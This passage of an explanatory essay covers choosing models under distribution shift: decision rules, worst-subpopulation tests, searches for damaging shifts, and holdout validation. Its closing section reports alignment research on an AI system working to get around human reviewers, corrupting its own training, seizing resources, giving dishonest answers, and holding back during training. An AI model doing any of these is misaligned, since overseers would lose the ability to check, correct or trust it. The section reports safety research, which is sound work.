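Scarce data can be a reason for or against worst-case preparation. Robust control did best when there were few experiments, because it protected against errors in a handful of unknown quantities. But worst-case training over many small groups needs a reliable estimate of each group's loss, which 30 patients rarely provide. A builder with little data may therefore want to be cautious about friction or mass, but train over fewer, larger groups.

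A builder who can correct the model after deployment can limit the damage from a wrong guess. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) measures this damage as ρ × k, where ρ is the most harm a single decision can do and k is the number of decisions the system makes before its builder can retrain it. If ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake, the builder can concentrate on average performance. Suppose an online shop makes 10,000 recommendations a day and a bad one loses at most $5. The shop can lose at most $50,000 between retrainings if it retrains daily, but up to $4.5 million if it retrains every 90 days.

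### From a list of environments to a criterion

A builder can apply these conditions in roughly this order:

1. List the environments that could arise, by name: a new scanner, another region, a spammer who knows the filter. Keep the source on the list, because nothing may change. Remove anything that nobody involved thinks possible.
2. Mark the environments that an opponent can bring about. Don't give these a fixed probability. Assume that the opponent will choose the worst one within its means.
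3. Estimate what failure would cost in each environment and how long it would take to notice and repair. If a failure is intolerable, don't trade it against average accuracy. Set a limit on it, or require a person's approval before the model acts there.
4. Train an ordinary model, and estimate the lowest loss achievable in each environment that has data. If the ordinary model comes close to it everywhere, use that model.
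5. Otherwise, give the environments that depend on chance a probability or a range of probabilities. With probabilities, choose the model with the lowest expected cost. With ranges, check whether the same model wins throughout.
6. If the choice still depends on probabilities that nobody can defend, minimise the largest regret. If the achievable losses are too uncertain for that, minimise the highest risk over groups large enough to measure.
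7. Test the result on environments left out of training. If it fails in a way that nobody had listed, return to step 1.

Many decisions should end at step 4. The decision about the kidney-transplant data would have ended there, because ordinary training on the pooled records did at least as well as the robust methods.

### A decision that a small change reverses

For example, a hospital group might have to choose between two models that read scans. One is tuned to its current scanners, and the other is trained for the worst case over those scanners and a new type that the supplier may introduce at the start of the year. The table gives invented costs for each model's errors over that year.

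| Model | Current scanners | New scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | $400,000 | $2,900,000 |
| Cautious | $500,000 | $600,000 |

Caution costs $100,000 if nothing changes and saves $2.3 million if the new scanners arrive. The two models have the same expected cost when the probability of new scanners is

100,000 / (100,000 + 2,300,000) = 4.2 per cent.

At a probability of 3 per cent, the tuned model is cheaper, with an expected cost of $475,000 against $503,000 for the cautious model. At 5 per cent, the cautious model is cheaper, at $505,000 against $525,000. A change in the cost of failure can also reverse the choice. At 4 per cent, the tuned model is $4,000 cheaper if its errors on new scanners cost $2.9 million, but $4,000 more expensive if they cost $3.1 million.

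Nobody can forecast a supplier's plans to within one percentage point, but choosing the wrong model costs little when the true probability is close to the break-even point. At 5 per cent, the tuned model's expected cost is only $20,000 higher than the cautious model's. Mistakes cost more further from break-even. If the hospital knows only that the probability is between 1 and 20 per cent, the cautious model's expected cost could be up to $76,000 higher than the tuned model's, while the tuned model's could be up to $380,000 higher than the cautious model's. This difference is a decent reason to choose the cautious model without a precise forecast.

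(The worst-case and regret rules both choose the cautious model here too, but they would still choose it if the probability were one in a million.)

Monitoring affects the choice of strategy more than a better forecast would. If the hospital keeps the cautious model in reserve and can switch to it after one month, the tuned model's cost with new scanners falls from $2.9 million to about $792,000. The probability of new scanners at which the two models break even rises from 4 to 34 per cent.

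### Estimating the loss in a known target

A builder who knows which population the model will serve can sometimes estimate the target risk beforehand. A common obstacle is that records contain outcomes only for some people, such as patients whom a doctor chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for these missing outcomes and for covariate shift together. On a database of electronic health records, their estimates followed the true target risk more closely than those from methods that corrected for only one.

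Their correction assumes that the records include the features that determined who got a label. Missing variables are a problem for language models too. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that ignoring them makes estimates of target performance too optimistic. It also derives a worst-case bound that accounts for them. Training against that bound gave better results after a shift than methods that assumed nothing was missing.

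### Measuring the worst subpopulation

Without a known target, the builder can ask how badly the model does on the worst subpopulation of a given size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, let the builder choose attributes Z, such as age and race, and define

μ(Z) = E[ loss | Z ].

The worst-subpopulation loss is the average of μ(Z) over the share α of people for whom it is highest. This is CVaR again, applied to expected losses instead of individual losses, which removes much of the noise. Suppose a model errs on 10 per cent of patients at random. The worst tenth of individual patients has an error rate of 100 per cent, while any subpopulation defined by age and race has an error rate of 10 per cent.

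Nobody observes μ(Z) directly, so the estimate takes several steps:

1. Set aside data that the model did not train on, and split them in two.
2. On one part, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from Z.
3. On the other part, select the share α of cases with the highest predicted loss.
4. Average the predicted losses of those cases, then correct the result using their actual losses, because errors in the second model would otherwise bias it.

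The builder can set α to the size of the smallest group that needs protection. Alternatively, the builder can fix an acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation size at which the model still meets it. A model that meets it for subpopulations as small as 5 per cent is much less fragile than one that meets it only down to 60 per cent.

Li, Namkoong and Xia tried the worst-subpopulation test on models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between people. They used data from 4,788 patients. Patients of each race aged 50 or over made up at least 5 per cent of the data, which suggested 5 per cent as a value for α. Linear regression predicted doses about as well as three alternatives, including XGBoost, and the test did not show it to be weaker than them. But all four models did badly on small subpopulations, with losses as much as six times the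 average at 5 per cent. The test therefore supported choosing linear regression, the simplest model, but also cast doubt on relying on any of the four.

In their other experiment, the test changed which of four networks a builder would choose to classify land use in satellite images. Three had been pretrained on ImageNet, and the fourth was based on CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million captioned images. All four were right about 60 per cent of the time on held-out images from 2013 or earlier. The best network by average loss on those images was a DenseNet trained with a penalty for features that work differently across domains. The best by worst-subpopulation loss on the same images was the CLIP network. The table shows the results on images from 2016 to 2018.

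| Model | Average loss, old images | Accuracy, new images | Accuracy, new images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet with penalty | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

The model with the best average loss later had the lowest accuracy, while the model that did best on the worst-subpopulation test had the highest. This is only one choice among four models, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The test is also practical, because a builder can apply it to a finished network that would take too much computation to train against the worst case.

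### Searching for a damaging shift

A worst-case subpopulation can meet a minimum size and still be unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. In training, doctors test 73 per cent of sick patients and 27 per cent of healthy ones. In the 20 per cent of each group on which the model does worst, every healthy patient gets a test and no sick patient does, which would not happen in any real hospital.

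An alternative is to name the mechanism that might change and limit how far it can move. Here the mechanism is the decision to order a test, and the shift adds δ to the log-odds that a test is ordered. With δ = 1 for everyone, the testing rate rises from 27 to 50 per cent among the healthy and from 73 to 88 per cent among the sick. With several mechanisms, δ becomes a list of numbers, and the builder looks for the most damaging list whose length as a vector is at most λ.

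One could estimate the loss under each δ with importance weights, but the estimates are noisy and the search is hard. Thams and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function instead:

loss under δ ≈ (current loss) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g and H describe how the loss responds to small changes. The builder can estimate both from source data, and fast algorithms exist for finding the maximum.

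They tested the search on a classifier that guesses gender from computer-generated faces, where they could simulate any shift and check the answer. Thirty-one numbers controlled how attributes such as baldness and lipstick depended on age and gender. Over 100 simulations, the classifier's accuracy was 91.2 per cent before any shift, 88.9 per cent under the shift found with importance weights and 87.4 per cent under the shift found with the quadratic method. The quadratic method found the more damaging shift in 96 per cent of simulations and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for importance weights. In one typical case, the shift it found did more harm than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

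Importance weights also underestimated accuracy, predicting 82.1 per cent for a shift where the true figure was 88.9. This was probably because the search tended to select shifts whose damage the noisy estimate exaggerated. The quadratic forecast was closer, at 86.3 per cent against a true figure of 87.4.

The limit λ still matters a great deal. Raising it from 2 to 8 increased the average drop in accuracy from about 4 to 23 per cent. The search also covers only mechanisms that the builder has named and measured. Thams and colleagues warn that a low worst-case loss can give false confidence if the real change is one the search did not cover.

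For language models, a related test estimates how bad the worst query will be. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives each query a risk, the chance that it draws out a harmful answer, and computes the probability that at least one of n queries has a risk above τ:

1 − P[ risk ≤ τ ]ⁿ.

If one query in 100,000 is that dangerous, a test with 1,000 queries has only a 1 per cent chance of including one, but a million users' queries almost certainly will. The builder therefore has to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) did so from 1,000 test queries to deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. Its extreme-value method had an average logarithmic error of 1.2 to 1.5, a factor of more than three, while fitting a standard log-normal curve gave errors of 2.0 to 2.5. Both methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the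 test queries, so they estimate rare failures under a best guess and do not cover a change of users.

### Holding out whole environments

A simpler test is to leave out an entire hospital, region or machine, train on the rest and test on the one left out. Leaving out random rows is not enough, because rows from one machine resemble each other. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured the difference on aircraft engines using prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. They set the width of the intervals from held-out data. A standard method's intervals contained the true value 96 per cent of the time when whole engines were held out, but 90 per cent when single rows were held out. For engines in the worst band of remaining life, the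 figures were 90 and 78 per cent.

Builders also hold out known domains to decide how cautious to be. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) leaves out one domain at a time and chooses the strength of worst-case training that works best on the omitted domains. This is sensible but circular, because builders use worst-case training to avoid guessing the target environment, and setting its strength this way assumes that the target will differ from the known domains about as much as they differ from each other.

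Lawal and colleagues illustrate how badly that assumption can fail. They tuned eight methods on source data from seven engineering datasets, then tested them under a mild shift and a hard one, such as concrete older than any in the training data. Improvements on source validation data predicted improvements without a shift and under the mild one, but under the hard shift the correlation was only 0.04. For one method, the setting chosen on source data raised the share of true values inside the intervals from 8 to 48 per cent on building-energy data but lowered it from 100 to 80 per cent on ship data. The intervals that contained 100 per cent were uninformative, however, because they were twice as wide as the whole range of true values. The study tuned ordinary settings rather than the radius of a candidate set, but a radius chosen on the same data would have the same problem.

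No validation scheme removes the circularity. A builder can at least make the guess explicit by choosing the radius to include a named shift and checking whether the preferred model changes when the radius is halved or doubled.

Another response is to let the model decline to answer. One method in the study does this when too few calibration cases resemble the new input. Under hard shifts it declined 85 per cent of the time on average, and 98 per cent on the five datasets where the target lay beyond the training range. Declining this often is reasonable if an engineer can take over but useless otherwise. The few answers it gave could still be unreliable. On the concrete data it answered only 3 per cent of cases, and its intervals contained the true value in just 67 per cent of those.

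### The dispute over worst-case reasoning in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how far to take worst-case reasoning. Some expect AI systems to be used where a single failure could be catastrophic. A system that fails once in a million decisions performs very well on average, but it will still fail about ten times in ten million. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) starts from this concern. It uses a harmless substitute task, filtering out stories in which someone gets injured, and has people use special tools to find failures to train on.

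Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, gives a stronger reason for pessimism: the AI may be the opponent. If ten clever people check the plans of a more capable system that is trying to get around them, they will probably miss something it finds. It doesn't help that only a tiny share of possible plans would be disastrous, because the system is looking for those plans.

But Shlegeris thinks that researchers often extend this argument too far. The training process is not trying to produce a dangerous model. If half the models it might produce are safe, the builder has a 50 per cent chance of getting a safe one, so at that stage it matters how common dangerous models are, not just whether they exist. He also says that worst-case assumptions can be useful even to people who don't believe them. Cryptographers, for example, assume that someone reads every message, because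 a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody does.

One commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* takes the opposing view, arguing that worst-case problems in machine learning are usually impossible to solve because of the no-free-lunch theorem. The commenter doubts that language models could resist even a fairly restricted adversary without losing accuracy on ordinary text. They accept worst-case assumptions about a particular aspect of the environment, but expect assumptions based on evidence to carry over quite far to advanced AI. Another commenter agrees that nobody can make good predictions in the worst case, but considers low worst-case regret a sensible goal.

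Plaut and colleagues show why low regret may not be enough when failures are permanent. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent can't tell which is which. Most algorithms with regret guarantees learn by trying everything, which is disastrous when a mistake can't be undone. Some definitions of regret avoid this difficulty by comparing the agent only with what is still achievable, so an agent in Hell counts as a success from then on.

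A regret guarantee can also be too loose to rule out catastrophes. Suppose total regret over T decisions is at most √T, which allows 1,000 units of regret over a million decisions. If each catastrophe adds 100 units of regret, the agent can cause ten of them and still satisfy the bound.

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a human mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that its average regret relative to the mentor, and the share of decisions on which it asks, can both fall towards zero even when some errors are permanent. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies reasonably well to similar ones. The guarantee is also very weak in complicated worlds, because total regret can grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Cutting the guaranteed average regret tenfold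 takes a million times as many decisions when n = 2, and 10²² times as many when n = 10.

Those who favour averages and regret can reply that builders should change the situation instead of preparing for every possible one, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do much harm. The builder can then keep retraining on whatever happens, and total regret should stay within a constant times ρk√T. That bound is proved only for convex losses, though Christiano expects something similar for neural networks.

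Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply this to an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, returns a written report, and loses everything else when its operators reset the data centre. The builder keeps training the system during use to hold the rate of dishonest answers below some level ε. The builder has to show that errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome, which is much easier than showing that there are no errors.

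The reply depends on the stakes staying low. Christiano's setting requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources, which are the ways an adversarial AI would do the most damage. Some worst-case reasoning is therefore still needed, but only about what the system could do between one correction and the next. Christiano adds that even when each decision has low stakes, a situation can deteriorate into disaster through thousands of small steps that people fail to understand. Buhl and colleagues concede that their sketch does not yet support a strong safety argument, partly because there is no reliable way to tell whether a model is holding back during training.
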